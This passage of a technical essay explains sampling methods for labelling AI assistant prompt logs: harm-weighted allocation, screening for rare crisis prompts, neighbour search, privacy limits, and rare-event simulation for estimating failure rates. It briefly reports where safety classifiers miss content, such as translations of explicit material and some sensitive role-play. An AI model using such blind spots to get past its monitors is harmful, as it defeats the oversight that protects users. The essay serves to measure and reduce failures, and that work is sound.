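Small departures from the best allocation add little error because the overall error changes slowly near its minimum. Cochran made this point about Neyman allocation, and Molefe and Clark (2015), in *Model-assisted optimal allocation for planned domains using composite estimation*, found something similar with data on 26 Swiss cantons. Their surveys had 10,000 respondents and aimed for good estimates of each canton. When they gave the national average no priority, requiring at least 113 respondents per canton raised their measure of error by at most about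 4%.

### Weighting by harm

Minimum quotas protect rare groups but don't reflect how bad their failures are. To include this, let w_h be the harm of one failure in stratum h, with an ordinary failure counting as 1. The developer now wants to estimate the total harm, Σ w_h · N_h · p_h. The variance of each stratum's contribution is multiplied by w_h², and the same argument as before gives

n_h proportional to w_h · N_h · S_h

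If costs differ, the right-hand side is again divided by √c_h.

Suppose the harm weights are 1 for ordinary requests, 10 for professional advice, and 1,000 for both crises and agent tasks. With equal costs, the formula allocates 5,506 labels to ordinary requests, 3,655 to professional advice, 8,557 to crises and 2,282 to agent tasks. But the log contains only 5,000 crises and 1,000 agent tasks.

#### Strata that are labelled completely

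When a formula assigns more labels than a stratum has prompts, the developer should label the whole stratum and divide the remaining budget among the other strata. Here that means labelling all 6,000 rare prompts and splitting the other 14,000 labels in the ratio 965,138 to 640,758, which gives 8,414 to ordinary requests and 5,586 to professional advice.

The developer must then check again, because the surplus may push another stratum over its limit. Wesołowski, Wieczorkowski and Wójciak (2021), in *Optimality of the recursive Neyman allocation*, proved that repeating these steps until no stratum exceeds its limit gives the best possible allocation. In their example, with 20 strata of 1,000 units and a sample of 8,000, two strata exceed their limits in the first round, another in the second and a fourth in the third. If the strata also have minimum quotas, a simple extension of the procedure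 can give the wrong answer. *Recursive Neyman Algorithm for Optimum Sample Allocation under Box Constraints* (2023) provides an algorithm for that case.

The new allocation gives a much more precise estimate of total harm. The true total in the example is 944,000 units. The standard error of the estimate is about 312,000 under ordinary Neyman allocation and 13,500 with harm weights, mainly because a completely labelled stratum has no sampling error. But the standard error of the overall failure rate rises from 0.073 to 0.106 percentage points.

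But labelling a group in full may be too expensive. With the costs above and a budget of $20,000, the harm-weighted formula gives about 2,664, 884, 2,070 and 221 labels, so neither rare group is fully labelled. Labelling every crisis prompt would use the whole budget.

### Are the harm weights arbitrary?

Nobody can show that a bad response in a crisis is exactly 1,000 times as harmful as a bad recipe. But leaving out harm weights doesn't avoid the judgment, because ordinary Neyman allocation gives every failure a weight of 1. It's more useful to check how much the answer depends on the weights. The next table changes some of them tenfold, assuming equal costs again:

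| Harm weights | Ordinary | Advice | Crises | Agent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 10, 1,000, 1,000 | 8,414 | 5,586 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| 1, 10, 10,000, 10,000 | 8,414 | 5,586 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| 1, 10, 100, 100 | 10,748 | 7,136 | 1,671 | 445 |
| 1, 1, 1,000, 1,000 | 13,128 | 872 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| 1, 100, 1,000, 1,000 | 2,082 | 13,820 | 3,235 | 863 |

Raising the weights on the rare groups from 1,000 to 10,000 doesn't change the sample, because people already label every prompt in those groups. Any weight above about 380 gives the same result. So two people could disagree about whether a failure in a crisis is 500 or 5,000 times as bad as an ordinary one and still choose the same sample.

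The weight on professional advice matters more than the weights on the two rarest groups because this group has 294,000 prompts and can use up almost the whole budget. Raising its weight from 10 to 100 takes labels away from every other group, including crises. A developer should therefore put more effort into estimating the harm of bad advice than into refining the two rarest groups' weights.

Survey statisticians make similar judgments. Molefe and Clark use a method by Longford that gives each region an "inferential priority" based on its population raised to a power the designer chooses. They also examine power allocation, which makes each region's sample size proportional to its population, N_h, raised to a power between 0 (equal allocation) and 1 (proportional allocation). In the Swiss data, power allocation with a well-chosen power did almost as well as the optimal design.

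#### Rules without harm weights

Some rules need neither harm weights nor estimated failure rates. These are the results of three of them for the invented log:

| Rule | Ordinary | Advice | Crises | Agent tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power allocation with square roots | 16,571 | 2,885 | 376 | 168 | 20,000 |
| Smallest worst-case margin of error in any group | 8,113 | 7,902 | 3,095 | 890 | 20,000 |
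| 95% chance of seeing a failure that affects 1 in 500 | 1,497 | 1,493 | 1,294 | 777 | 5,061 |

The second is a minimax rule, which minimises the largest margin of error any group could have. The margin is largest when the failure rate is 50%, so the rule assumes that rate in every group and then equalises the margins. Each group's estimated failure rate would be accurate to within about 1.1 percentage points.

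The allocation depends heavily on what the rule is meant to protect. *Screen Before You Add* (2026) describes a minimax rule that protects the overall estimate by applying Neyman allocation to the largest variance each stratum could have. For pass-or-fail judgments with no other information, that variance is practically the same in every stratum, so the rule reduces to proportional allocation and agent tasks again get 2 labels.

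Protecting each group separately gives an allocation fairly close to the harm-weighted one, but the allocation then depends on how the developer draws the groups. If the developer split ordinary requests into ten equal topics, those topics together would get more than 80% of the labels. The developer therefore still makes a judgment about importance when choosing the groups.

The detection target in the last row is easier to explain to someone outside the field. It applies the 3/p calculation to each stratum separately, where p is the failure frequency the developer wants to detect. Small strata need fewer labels because each label covers a larger share of the stratum. *On sample allocation for efficient domain estimation* (2012) applies a similar approach to surveys, looking for the smallest sample that meets precision targets for each stratum and for the population.

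The target of 1 in 500 is also a judgment about harm, and finding one example of a failure is not enough to measure how often it occurs or to train the model to avoid it. But the target works well as a minimum quota. It uses only about a quarter of the budget, and the rest can be allocated using harm weights. It would also have corrected two rows of the earlier table, raising agent tasks from 445 to 777 and advice from 872 to 1,493.

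### From estimation to training

These formulas are all designed to measure failures accurately, whereas a training sample should reduce them, and the two goals can conflict. If the assistant failed on every agent task, S_h would be zero, and Neyman's formula would assign that group only the minimum number of labels. A few labels are enough to measure a 100% failure rate, but training the assistant to do better might take hundreds. The formula also treats failure rates of 20% and 80% identically, since both give an S_h of 0.4.

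Statisticians treat estimating averages and training a predictor as separate problems. *Learning from Biased and Costly Data Sources* (2026), for example, considers them separately in its analysis of how to spend a data-collection budget. The tests of allocation on language models described above measured only estimation error, so they don't show which allocation would produce the best assistant.

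For training, a label's value depends on how much it improves the assistant's behaviour, including on other prompts. In the invented hold-out test, leaving out a category's own prompts led to 2,940 extra failures in professional advice and 180 in agent tasks. With harm weights of 10 and 1,000, those failures amount to 29,400 units of harm from advice and 180,000 from agent tasks. The harm-weighted formula still gives advice more than five times as many labels, because the log has no more agent tasks to label. A developer might get better results by moving some of the 5,586 advice labels to newly written agent tasks, then training again and checking which failure rates fall.

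## Finding rare high-stakes prompts in large logs

Before developers can devote thousands of labels to crises, they have to identify which prompts in the log are crises. Survey researchers have the same problem with groups such as people who have a rare illness. According to *Methods for oversampling rare subpopulations in social surveys*, oversampling is fairly simple when the sampling frame shows who belongs to the group, and a major challenge when it doesn't. A prompt log usually doesn't show which prompts are crises, so developers have to search for them.

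### Published base rates

Figures from AI labs give a rough idea of how many sensitive prompts to expect. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reported an early rate for prompts to OpenAI's models. OpenAI published estimates for ChatGPT in October 2025. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used automated ratings of 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service.

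| Signal | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm content | 0.04% of prompts | Markov and colleagues |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% of weekly users | OpenAI |
| Explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent | 0.05% of messages | OpenAI |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% of weekly users, 0.01% of messages | OpenAI |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% of weekly users, 0.03% of messages | OpenAI |
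| Severe vulnerability of the user | About 1 in 300 conversations | Sharma and colleagues |
| Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | Under 1 in 1,000 conversations | Sharma and colleagues |

The unit matters when comparing these rates, because the share of users who mention suicide in a week can be higher than the share of messages that do. A person who sends a hundred messages may mention it in only one. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users around that time, so 0.15% of them would be about 1.2 million people a week.

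The definition of high stakes matters even more. Severe vulnerability is a broader category than acute crisis, which may explain why its rate is higher. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a study by a Stanford laboratory in which more than half of Claude conversations involved "consequential" tasks, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo. A developer who defined high stakes that broadly would easily find examples, but few would be emergencies.

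### Two-phase sampling

The standard survey method for rare groups is to screen many people cheaply and then examine a smaller number carefully. *Sampling Rare Populations* (Kalton and Anderson, 1986) describes a survey of neurological disorders in a rural American county. Households first answered a questionnaire, and a neurologist then examined only the people whose answers suggested a disorder.

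For prompts, two-phase sampling works like this:

1. Take the whole log, or a large random sample of it, and have a cheap classifier score each prompt for how likely it is to belong to the rare group.
2. Divide the prompts into bands by score.
3. Draw a random sample from each band. Take most or all of the high-scoring prompts and a small fraction of the low-scoring ones.
4. Have people check which of the sampled prompts really belong to the group.
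5. Collect preference judgments on the confirmed prompts. When estimating figures for the whole log, use the design weight for each band.

The method saves money only if screening is much cheaper than checking. Kalton and Anderson cite the statistician Deming, who suggested that the second phase should cost at least 6 times as much per case as the first, and preferably 40 times or more. Screening with language models easily meets this condition. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) estimates that it cost $48.81 for AI models to summarise and group 100,000 conversations, or about a twentieth of a cent each. If a person charges $1 to check a prompt, checking costs about 2,000 times as much as screening.

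#### Screening the invented log

Suppose a classifier detects 80% of the 5,000 crises in the invented log (its recall, or sensitivity) and wrongly flags 0.5% of the other prompts (its false-positive rate). It flags 4,000 crises and 49,975 other prompts, so only 7.4% of the roughly 54,000 flagged prompts are real crises.

OpenAI also has to accept false alarms to get useful recall, and compares its screening to testing for a rare disease.

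Dividing the flagged prompts by score helps because those with high scores are more likely to be real. Suppose the developer uses three bands and can afford 27,200 checks:

| Score | Prompts | Real crises | Prompts checked | Crises found | Design weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 8,000 | 2,800 | 8,000 | 2,800 | 1 |
| Medium | 46,000 | 1,200 | 9,200 | 240 | 5 |
| Low (not flagged) | 9,946,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | About 1 | 995 |

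The checks find about 3,040 crises, while a simple random sample of the same size would find about 14. The weighted estimate of the total is 2,800 + 240 × 5 + 1 × 995 = 4,995, but it depends heavily on how many crises are among the 10,000 low-scoring prompts. More than a third of the time there would be none, and the estimate would be 4,000. With two, it would be almost 6,000.

The best way to split checks between flagged and unflagged prompts depends on the purpose. If the developer wants to estimate how often the assistant fails across all crises, Kalton and Anderson's formula gives the ratio of the flagged sampling rate to the unflagged rate. When every check takes the same effort, the ratio is √(P₁/P₂), where P₁ and P₂ are the shares of flagged and unflagged prompts that are real crises. Here it is √(0.074/0.0001), or about 27. Out of 20,000 checks, about 2,600 would go to flagged prompts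 and 17,400 to unflagged ones, and the unflagged sample would contain about two crises. A developer who mainly wants training examples would check far more flagged prompts.

#### OpenAI's moderation classifier

Markov and colleagues used a version of this design to collect training data for a classifier of harmful content. They scored a large random sample of real traffic with their latest model, then chose some prompts for labelling at random, some with high scores, and some with scores close to 0.5, where the model was least certain. Each round of labels improved the classifier for the next round.

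In one experiment, researchers scored 500,000 samples per round and labelled about 2,000. Self-harm content made up 1.85% of the samples chosen by the combined method and 0.09% of those chosen purely at random, or about 37 examples per 2,000 labels compared with 2. The self-harm category included graphic descriptions of self-harm and support for it, so some of these examples may not have involved a person in crisis.

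### The cases a screen misses

Kalton and Anderson say that many surveys examine only the people the screen flags. They warn that if the unflagged group is large, the cases missed in it can be a sizeable part of the rare population, even if they are a small proportion of the group. In the invented log, only about 1 in 10,000 unflagged prompts is a crisis, but these missed crises make up a fifth of all crises.

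Random checks give little information about such a large group. If 10,000 checks find no crises, the developer could still have missed nearly 3,000, by the rule of three, which would mean a recall of only 57%. To estimate the number missed to within about 20%, the developer would have to find around 100 of them, which would take about a million checks.

A developer could lower the classifier's threshold instead. Kalton and Anderson describe a study of deafness in children that used a looser definition of hearing loss for the first test at home than for the second test in a laboratory. Suppose a looser threshold raises recall to 95% and the false-positive rate to 5%. The classifier then misses only 250 crises but flags about 504,500 prompts, fewer than 1% of which are real crises. The developer could put the extra flagged prompts in another band and sample it lightly.

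Another option is to run a stronger and more expensive model on some of the unflagged prompts, as Rafe and Das did with Texas crash reports. A random sample of one million unflagged prompts would contain about 100 crises. If the stronger model detected 80 of these and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the other prompts, people would need to check about 1,080 prompts to find the 80 crises.

The harder problem is that a classifier tends to miss crises that are unlike its training examples, so the ones it misses are not a random sample. OpenAI says that signs of risk can be subtle, spread across several messages or buried in otherwise ordinary conversations. For example, someone may ask how to cancel a lease and find a new home for a dog, and only their earlier messages show that they are in crisis.

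Tamkin and colleagues found similar gaps in Anthropic's safety classifiers by comparing the classifiers' results with a second model's ratings. The classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit content, and they flagged only 31% of the conversations in a group that involved unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. These conversations involved possible misuse rather than people in crisis, but they show that a classifier can miss much more in some kinds of conversation than in others.

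The assistant may also do worse on the crises that the classifier misses. Both are usually language models, and an indirect message that leads one to err may do the same to the other. Suppose the assistant fails in 5% of the 4,000 flagged crises and 40% of the 1,000 missed ones, which makes 200 and 400 failures. The true failure rate is then 12%, but an estimate from flagged prompts alone would be about 5%, and the sample would include none of the missed crises, which account for two-thirds of the failures.

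Deming's guideline is about whether screening saves money, and it doesn't account for the harm in the cases a screen misses. As Kalton and Anderson report it, the proportion of false negatives should be less than a quarter of the rare group's share of the population, which here means a recall above about 75%, a threshold the invented screen meets.

### Combining several frames

A second source of prompts can supply crisis prompts that the classifier misses. Survey researchers often have partial lists of a rare population, such as hospital records, and combine them with a sample of the general population. For a study of deaf people in Washington in the 1960s, researchers compiled a list from schools, organisations and social agencies, and tried to include everyone on it in the study. They also surveyed 1 in 120 of the general population to check how complete the list was.

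A developer's partial lists might include complaints, support requests and conversations that users chose to share. Anthropic has tested how Claude models handle suicide and self-harm by taking real conversations that users shared through the Feedback button and having newer models continue them from the middle.

These lists can also help measure the classifier's recall. If users reported 200 conversations that turned out to be crises and the classifier flags only 120 of them, its recall on those conversations is 60%. The figure may not apply to crises that nobody reports, but it could reveal a serious weakness without checking a million random conversations.

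When the frames overlap, some prompts have more than one chance of selection. Suppose the developer independently samples half of the reported prompts and a quarter of the flagged ones. A prompt on both lists has an inclusion probability of

0.5 + 0.25 − 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625

A prompt that the classifier flagged and someone also reported has a design weight of 1.6, compared with 4 for a prompt that was only flagged. A simpler solution is to remove reported prompts from the flagged list before sampling, provided the developer can match the records reliably.

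Complaints and low ratings are a poor guide to some kinds of harm. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions were rated positively more often than average. A search that started from complaints would therefore miss many of them.

### Searching the neighbours of each hit

Once a developer has found a prompt about an unusual crisis, similar prompts may be nearby. *Adaptive Cluster Sampling* (Thompson, 1989) develops this idea for populations that are both rare and clustered, such as endangered birds. Researchers start by searching a random sample of locations. Whenever they find a bird, they also search the neighbouring locations, and they repeat this wherever they find more birds. In Thompson's illustration, an initial sample of 10 squares out of 400 grew to 45.

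A language model can convert each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Prompts with similar meanings usually have embeddings that are close together. The developer can therefore label a random sample, then label every prompt within a fixed distance of each crisis prompt found, and repeat this step around any new crisis prompts.

In Thompson's terms, a network is a set of connected hits, and edge units are the neighbours at its border that are not hits. Suppose a random sample of 20,000 prompts contains 10 crises, each in a separate network of 50, and each network has 200 edge units. Searching the neighbours requires 2,490 more labels and finds another 490 crises. About one in five of the extra labels finds a crisis, compared with 1 in 2,000 for random sampling.

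The final sample greatly exaggerates how common crises are. It has 500 crises among 22,490 prompts, or 2.2%, when the true share is 0.05%. One of Thompson's corrections replaces the value of each prompt in the initial sample with the average for its network:

estimate = (1/n₁) · Σ m_k, with the sum running over the n₁ prompts in the initial sample

Here m_k is the average over the network that contains prompt k, and an isolated prompt that is not a crisis counts as a network of one. If crises count as 1 and other prompts as 0, the 10 initial crises each contribute 1, and the estimate is 10/20,000, or 0.05%. The 490 extra crises don't change this estimate, but they are useful for training. They also help the developer estimate how often the assistant fails in crises, because the developer can average the failures over each whole network.

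Thompson's method requires neighbourhoods to be symmetric, meaning that if A is a neighbour of B, then B must be a neighbour of A. Counting every prompt within a fixed distance as a neighbour satisfies this condition, but counting the ten nearest prompts does not. An unusual prompt may have a common prompt among its ten nearest without being among the common prompt's ten nearest.

According to *Two-stage sequential sampling* (2005), edge units have limited the efficiency and use of adaptive cluster sampling. In a log of prompts, the edge units around a crisis might include song lyrics, novels and students' questions about suicide prevention. Anthropic's classifier for suicide and self-harm also flags fictional scenarios. This is reasonable for showing people a helpline, but it creates extra work for someone collecting real crises.

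#### Evidence from image search

In *Similarity Search for Efficient Active Learning and Search of Rare Concepts*, Coleman, Chou and colleagues (2020) tested a related method on images. They first trained a simple classifier on 5 examples of a rare concept and 95 other images. In each round, the classifier scored only the nearest neighbours of labelled images. They then labelled the 100 most likely candidates and retrained the classifier, until they had 2,000 labels per concept.

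In ImageNet, a public collection where each concept made up 0.1–0.2% of the images, the method found 74.2% of the examples while considering only 6% of the collection. Scoring every image found 74.5%, so restricting the search to neighbours barely reduced the share found. In OpenImages, with concepts as rare as 1 in 50,000, both approaches found only about 35%. Incomplete labels in OpenImages probably explain part of the drop. Some concepts also had more than 2,000 examples, too many to find within the budget.

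The trained classifiers also did better on concepts whose images were close together, such as monster trucks and blackberries, than on scattered ones, such as "meal" and "electric blue". Crisis messages may include both kinds. Those that mention an overdose are probably close together, but the question about the lease and the dog may be surrounded by ordinary questions about moving house.

Neighbour search cannot reach an isolated group of prompts until someone finds its first member, so developers still need random checks of low-scoring prompts. Neighbour search makes those checks more useful. If 10,000 checks find one crisis prompt that the classifier missed, and that prompt has 49 close neighbours of the same kind, labelling a few hundred more prompts might find all 49. The developer could then add them to the classifier's training data.

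### Privacy limits

All of these methods eventually require someone to read messages from people in trouble. Clio, the Anthropic system described by Tamkin and colleagues, avoids this by showing analysts only summaries of many conversations. A model, instructed to leave out private information, extracts features of each conversation, such as its topic. Clio then groups similar conversations, and another model describes each group. Clio drops groups with too few conversations or accounts, and a final check removes any description that still contains private details.

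These protections hide rare cases by design. Clio finds only patterns that many conversations share, so Tamkin and colleagues warn that it won't help find a one-off case of serious misuse. It would miss a single unusual crisis for the same reason.

In 2026, Anthropic let three outside research groups use the system, now called Anthropic Insights, to study about 250,000 conversations each. If 0.05% of such a sample were crises, it would contain about 125. Those could form a visible group if the minimum were 50, but the dozen or so that involved a child could not. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) says the system merges some small groups into larger ones, and that the company plans to raise the minimum number of users substantially. A higher minimum would protect users better, but it would also hide more kinds of crisis.

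Privacy also makes mistakes harder to find. The outside groups tested their questions on WildChat, where they could read the conversations, but Anthropic reports that some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on real Claude traffic, where nobody could check the categories against the underlying conversations. The appendix advises against using the size of a group to measure how common a behaviour is, and recommends classifiers with fixed categories instead. Sharma and colleagues were also restricted to analysing single conversations, which would make it difficult to recognise a crisis that develops over several.

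Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed in *CLIOPATRA* that aggregated summaries can still reveal details about individuals. They name URANIA as a system with formal privacy guarantees. Such guarantees typically limit how much any one person's data can affect the results, so they would make one person's crisis even harder to detect.

Anthropic relaxes some of these protections when it looks for misuse. According to Tamkin and colleagues, its safety investigations do not use the minimum group sizes or the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can link the results to accounts. But someone in crisis usually hasn't broken the company's rules, so using their messages for training needs a different justification, such as consent.

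Requiring consent can also exclude a disproportionate share of crises, because people may be less willing to share their most sensitive conversations. Suppose 60% of prompts in the invented log come from people who allow their use in training, but only 30% of crises do. The developer can then use at most 1,500 of the 5,000 crises, and a classifier with 80% recall would find 1,200 of them.

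## Using rare-event simulation to find failures and estimate their rates

Failures can be harder to search for in a log than crises, which are recognizable from the text. A prompt that leads an assistant to delete the wrong folder may look completely ordinary, so the developer discovers the failure only by running the prompt.

Random sampling finds such prompts slowly. OpenAI acknowledges that a million simulated conversations would probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million. Unfamiliar kinds of failure have to be much more common before anyone notices them. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues assumed that their automated audit would catch any new kind of failure that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 responses, which put the detection limit at roughly 1 in 35,000.

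Failures with rates well below that limit can still happen often. ChatGPT reportedly receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day (cited in Liu, Didier et al., 2026, *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*). At that volume, a failure on one message in 10 million would happen about 250 times a day.

Williams and colleagues suggest that future simulations could oversample conversations where misbehaviour is more likely, then correct for the resulting bias. Physicists and engineers have used such methods, called rare-event simulation, for decades.

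### Importance sampling over prompts

Let f(x) be the probability that the assistant fails on prompt x. It can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, because models choose their words partly at random. The overall failure rate is

μ = Σ p(x) · f(x), with the sum running over all possible prompts x

If the developer runs n prompts drawn from p(x), the share of failures estimates μ with a relative standard error of about 1/√(nμ). For a failure rate of 1 in 10 million, reducing that error to 10% takes a billion runs.

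Importance sampling draws the prompts from a different distribution, g(x), called the proposal, which favours prompts likely to cause failures. Each failure then gets a weight of p(x)/g(x):

estimate = (1/n) · Σ F_i · p(x_i) / g(x_i), with the sum running over the n runs

Here F_i is 1 if the assistant failed in run i and 0 otherwise. A run samples prompt x with probability g(x), the assistant then fails with probability f(x), and each failure is weighted by p(x)/g(x). Multiplying these three terms cancels g(x) and leaves p(x) · f(x), which is the prompt's share of μ. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning it equals μ on average over repeated samples. The weight serves the same purpose as a design weight in a survey.

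The cancellation requires g(x) to be positive for every prompt that users might send and that could cause a failure. Statisticians call this the support condition. If the proposal leaves out such a prompt, the estimate is too low on average, and more runs will not correct it.

Even when the condition holds, the variance depends heavily on the proposal:

variance = (1/n) · [Σ p(x)² · f(x) / g(x) − μ²]

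A term in this sum becomes very large when a prompt can cause failures but g(x) is tiny compared with p(x). If every prompt either always fails or never does, the ideal proposal is proportional to p(x) · f(x). Every run would then be a failure with weight μ, so a single run would give μ exactly. Nobody can use this proposal directly, because it requires knowing which prompts fail, but methods can try to approximate it.

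*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the same formula for prompts that fail only some of the time. With one response per prompt, however, the variance for these prompts is lowest when g(x) is proportional to p(x) · √f(x). If every prompt had at least a small chance of failing, sampling in proportion to p(x) · f(x) would be no better than random sampling.

### An example with two kinds of failure

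Suppose an assistant manages files. The user asks it to delete something in 1% of prompts, and, independently, 1% of prompts contain conflicting instructions about which folder to use. The assistant fails whenever both happen, which is on 1 prompt in 10,000. If the developer can run at most 10,000 prompts, a random sample of that size contains one failure on average and has a 37% chance of containing none.

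The developer suspects that deletion and conflicting instructions are risky, and builds a proposal distribution in which each appears in half of the prompts. A quarter of the prompts have both, so 10,000 runs produce about 2,500 failures. Each failure has a weight of 0.0001/0.25, or 0.0004, and 2,500 × 0.0004 / 10,000 gives the correct rate of 1 in 10,000. The relative standard error is about 1.7%. Random sampling would need about 33 million runs to match that precision.

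Suppose the assistant also fails when a user asks it to copy a file over another with the same name. These requests make up another 1 in 10,000 prompts and involve neither deletion nor conflicting instructions, so the true failure rate is 2 in 10,000. The proposal has cut the share of prompts with neither feature from 98% to 25%, so 10,000 runs contain only 0.26 copying failures on average. About 77% of the time there are none, and the developer reports half the true rate with an apparent error of less than 2%. If one copying failure appears, its weight is 3.9, and the estimate rises to about two and a half times the true rate.

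Defensive mixing reduces this risk by drawing a share λ of the prompts from p(x) and the rest from the proposal:

g_mix(x) = (1 − λ) · g(x) + λ · p(x)

No weight can then exceed 1/λ, so the variance can be at most about 1/λ times that of random sampling. The next table uses λ = 0.5:

| Sampling method | Deletion failures in 10,000 runs | Copying failures in 10,000 runs | Chance of no copying failure | Relative standard error of the total |
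|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1 | 1 | 37% | 71% |
| Skewed proposal | 2,500 | 0.26 | 77% | 99% |
| Half of each | 1,250 | 0.63 | 53% | 63% |

The mixture does slightly better than random sampling and much better than the skewed proposal, but it still misses the copying failures more than half the time.

The developer in this example knows p(x) exactly, but with real traffic nobody knows the probability that a user will send a particular sentence. The simplest solution is to sample from a log, where every prompt counts equally, and give suspicious prompts a higher chance of selection. The log has to be large enough to contain rare failures. The invented log of 10,000,000 prompts would contain, on average, one prompt that causes a 1-in-10-million failure. A language model can also write new prompts, but the developer can't weight the failures they cause without a way to calculate how often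 users would send those prompts.

### The cross-entropy method

A developer who has no suspicions to start from can let the failures themselves shape the proposal. The cross-entropy method does this in a loop. It needs prompts with features that can vary, such as the type of task, the language and the tools. In the version that Kim and colleagues used, the steps are:

1. Start with a proposal equal to p(x).
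2. Draw a batch of prompts from the proposal, run the model on them and keep the ones that fail.
3. For each value of each feature, calculate its share of the failures, weighting each failure by p(x)/g(x).
4. Move the proposal part of the way towards those shares. Kim and colleagues moved it 10% of the way each time.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4. They used ten rounds.
6. Mix in some of p(x) as a defence, and estimate the failure rate by importance sampling.

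In the file example, suppose the first 10,000 runs contain one deletion failure and no copying failures. Deletion and conflicting instructions each appear in 100% of the failures, so moving each one's share of prompts 10% of the way toward its share of failures raises it from 1% to 10.9%. The next batch contains about 119 deletion failures, and the one after that about 390.

The proposal changes only when a batch contains a failure, so the loop cannot make progress until it finds the first one. This version also adjusts each feature separately, so it handles combinations of features poorly. If deletion fails only with conflicting instructions and copying fails only in long conversations, the proposal will also give more weight to deletion in long conversations, where no failures occur.

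#### Savings on maths problems

Kim and colleagues tested the method on school maths problems. They took nine templates and varied the names and numbers to produce about 100,000 problems from each, so they knew p(x) exactly. To reduce random errors, they had the model answer each problem several times and counted a failure if the majority vote was wrong.

The failures were concentrated on a few inputs. In one template about juggling balls, 82% of failures by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b involved the fraction 2/7. In another, about sugar and water, 86% of failures by Qwen2.5-Math-7B occurred when the problem mentioned one part water, which led the model to convert unnecessarily between cups and teaspoons.

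The abstract reports that the method needed up to 156 times fewer runs than random sampling for the same precision. That figure comes from Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a single template, with 16 answers per vote. With 4 answers per vote, the method needed only 6% fewer runs on the same model and template. Across the 17 combinations of model and template with results for the largest votes, the median reduction was 4.6-fold when 10% of prompts came from p(x). For the smallest votes, it was about 2-fold. Larger votes help because they bring each problem closer to always failing or never failing.

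Even these savings may be optimistic. They come from the most efficient batch sizes in each case, which a developer would not know in advance, and they exclude combinations with too few failures to measure reliably. The failure rates discussed, from 0.025% to 2.6%, are also at least 2,500 times as high as 1 in 10 million.

### Multilevel splitting

Splitting approaches a rare failure through a series of less severe events. It requires a score, s, for how close each response comes to the failure. If τ is the score that counts as a failure, and L₁, L₂ and so on are lower thresholds, then

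P(s ≥ τ) = P(s ≥ L₁) · P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) · … · P(s ≥ τ | s ≥ L_m)

Each factor is large enough to estimate from a modest sample:

1. Draw 1,000 prompts from p(x), run the model and score the responses.
2. Set a threshold that the top 10% of responses reach, and discard the other prompts.
3. Make small random changes to the surviving prompts until there are 1,000 again. Reject any change that takes the score below the threshold, and accept the rest by a rule that keeps common prompts more likely than unusual ones, as in p(x).
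4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until at least 10% of the responses count as failures.

If this takes six thresholds, and 100 of the last 1,000 responses are failures, the estimated rate is 0.1⁶ × 0.1, or 1 in 10 million. The whole procedure takes about 7,000 runs. If the prompts at each level were independent, the relative standard error would be about 25%. Random sampling would need about 160 million runs to match that. In practice the error is larger, because many of the prompts at each level are variations on the same few survivors.

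The main difficulty is finding a score that rises gradually as prompts get closer to causing a failure. An assistant that deletes a database on one prompt may show no sign of doing so on slightly different prompts. A developer could try to create a gradual score by scoring partial steps toward the failure, such as opening the wrong folder or skipping a request for confirmation.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) studies failures that have a natural scale. It tests ten open models for excessively long responses and endless repetition, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for long responses alone. Its method, RareTrap, uses the embeddings of a separate language model to convert a short list of random numbers into a string of tokens. Changing the numbers slightly produces a related prompt, and the distribution of the numbers determines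 p(x). RareTrap could estimate some rates with as few as 200 runs.

These strings of tokens don't have to resemble anything a person would type. Eshra and colleagues say their rates are controlled measures for comparing models, not estimates of how often a failure happens in deployment. The rates also varied substantially depending on which separate model built the prompts.

### A comparison of estimators on small models

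Methods for estimating rare rates are hard to test because the true rate must be known. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) used models small enough to run billions of times, so their true rates could be measured. The paper compared methods for estimating how often a random input would make a model produce one particular token. Some methods used importance sampling over inputs, and others extrapolated from the model's internal activations. For two of the models, importance sampling had an average loss of 2.2 to 3.3, compared with 3.8 and 4.9 for quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), the best activation method.

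*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (July 2026) reached a less favourable conclusion about importance sampling. Parulekar and Liu used the same true rates, which came from 4.3 billion runs per type of input, and looked at tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no input that produced the token and gave an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton had used the known answers to adjust every method's estimates before scoring them, which is impossible when a failure's rate is unknown.

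Parulekar and Liu also tested a form of splitting that works on internal activations. On average, its estimates were closer to the truth than those of QLD, which tended to be too high, but they varied more. With roughly equal penalties for overestimates and underestimates, splitting performed better than QLD on the one- and four-layer models and about as well on the two-layer model. With a heavy penalty for underestimates, QLD performed better. A developer deciding whether an agent is safe to release might therefore prefer QLD, while one dividing labels among several known failures might prefer splitting.

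Both studies used tiny models and inputs made of independent random tokens, so the rankings may not hold for a modern assistant. Searching activations may also find failures that don't correspond to any real prompt, which would leave people with nothing to label.

### Forecasting from the worst prompts

Importance sampling and splitting need failures, or at least near misses. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures from prompts that had not yet caused any. For a few hundred prompts, they measured f(x), which they call the elicitation probability, and used the highest values to forecast the highest value among many more prompts.

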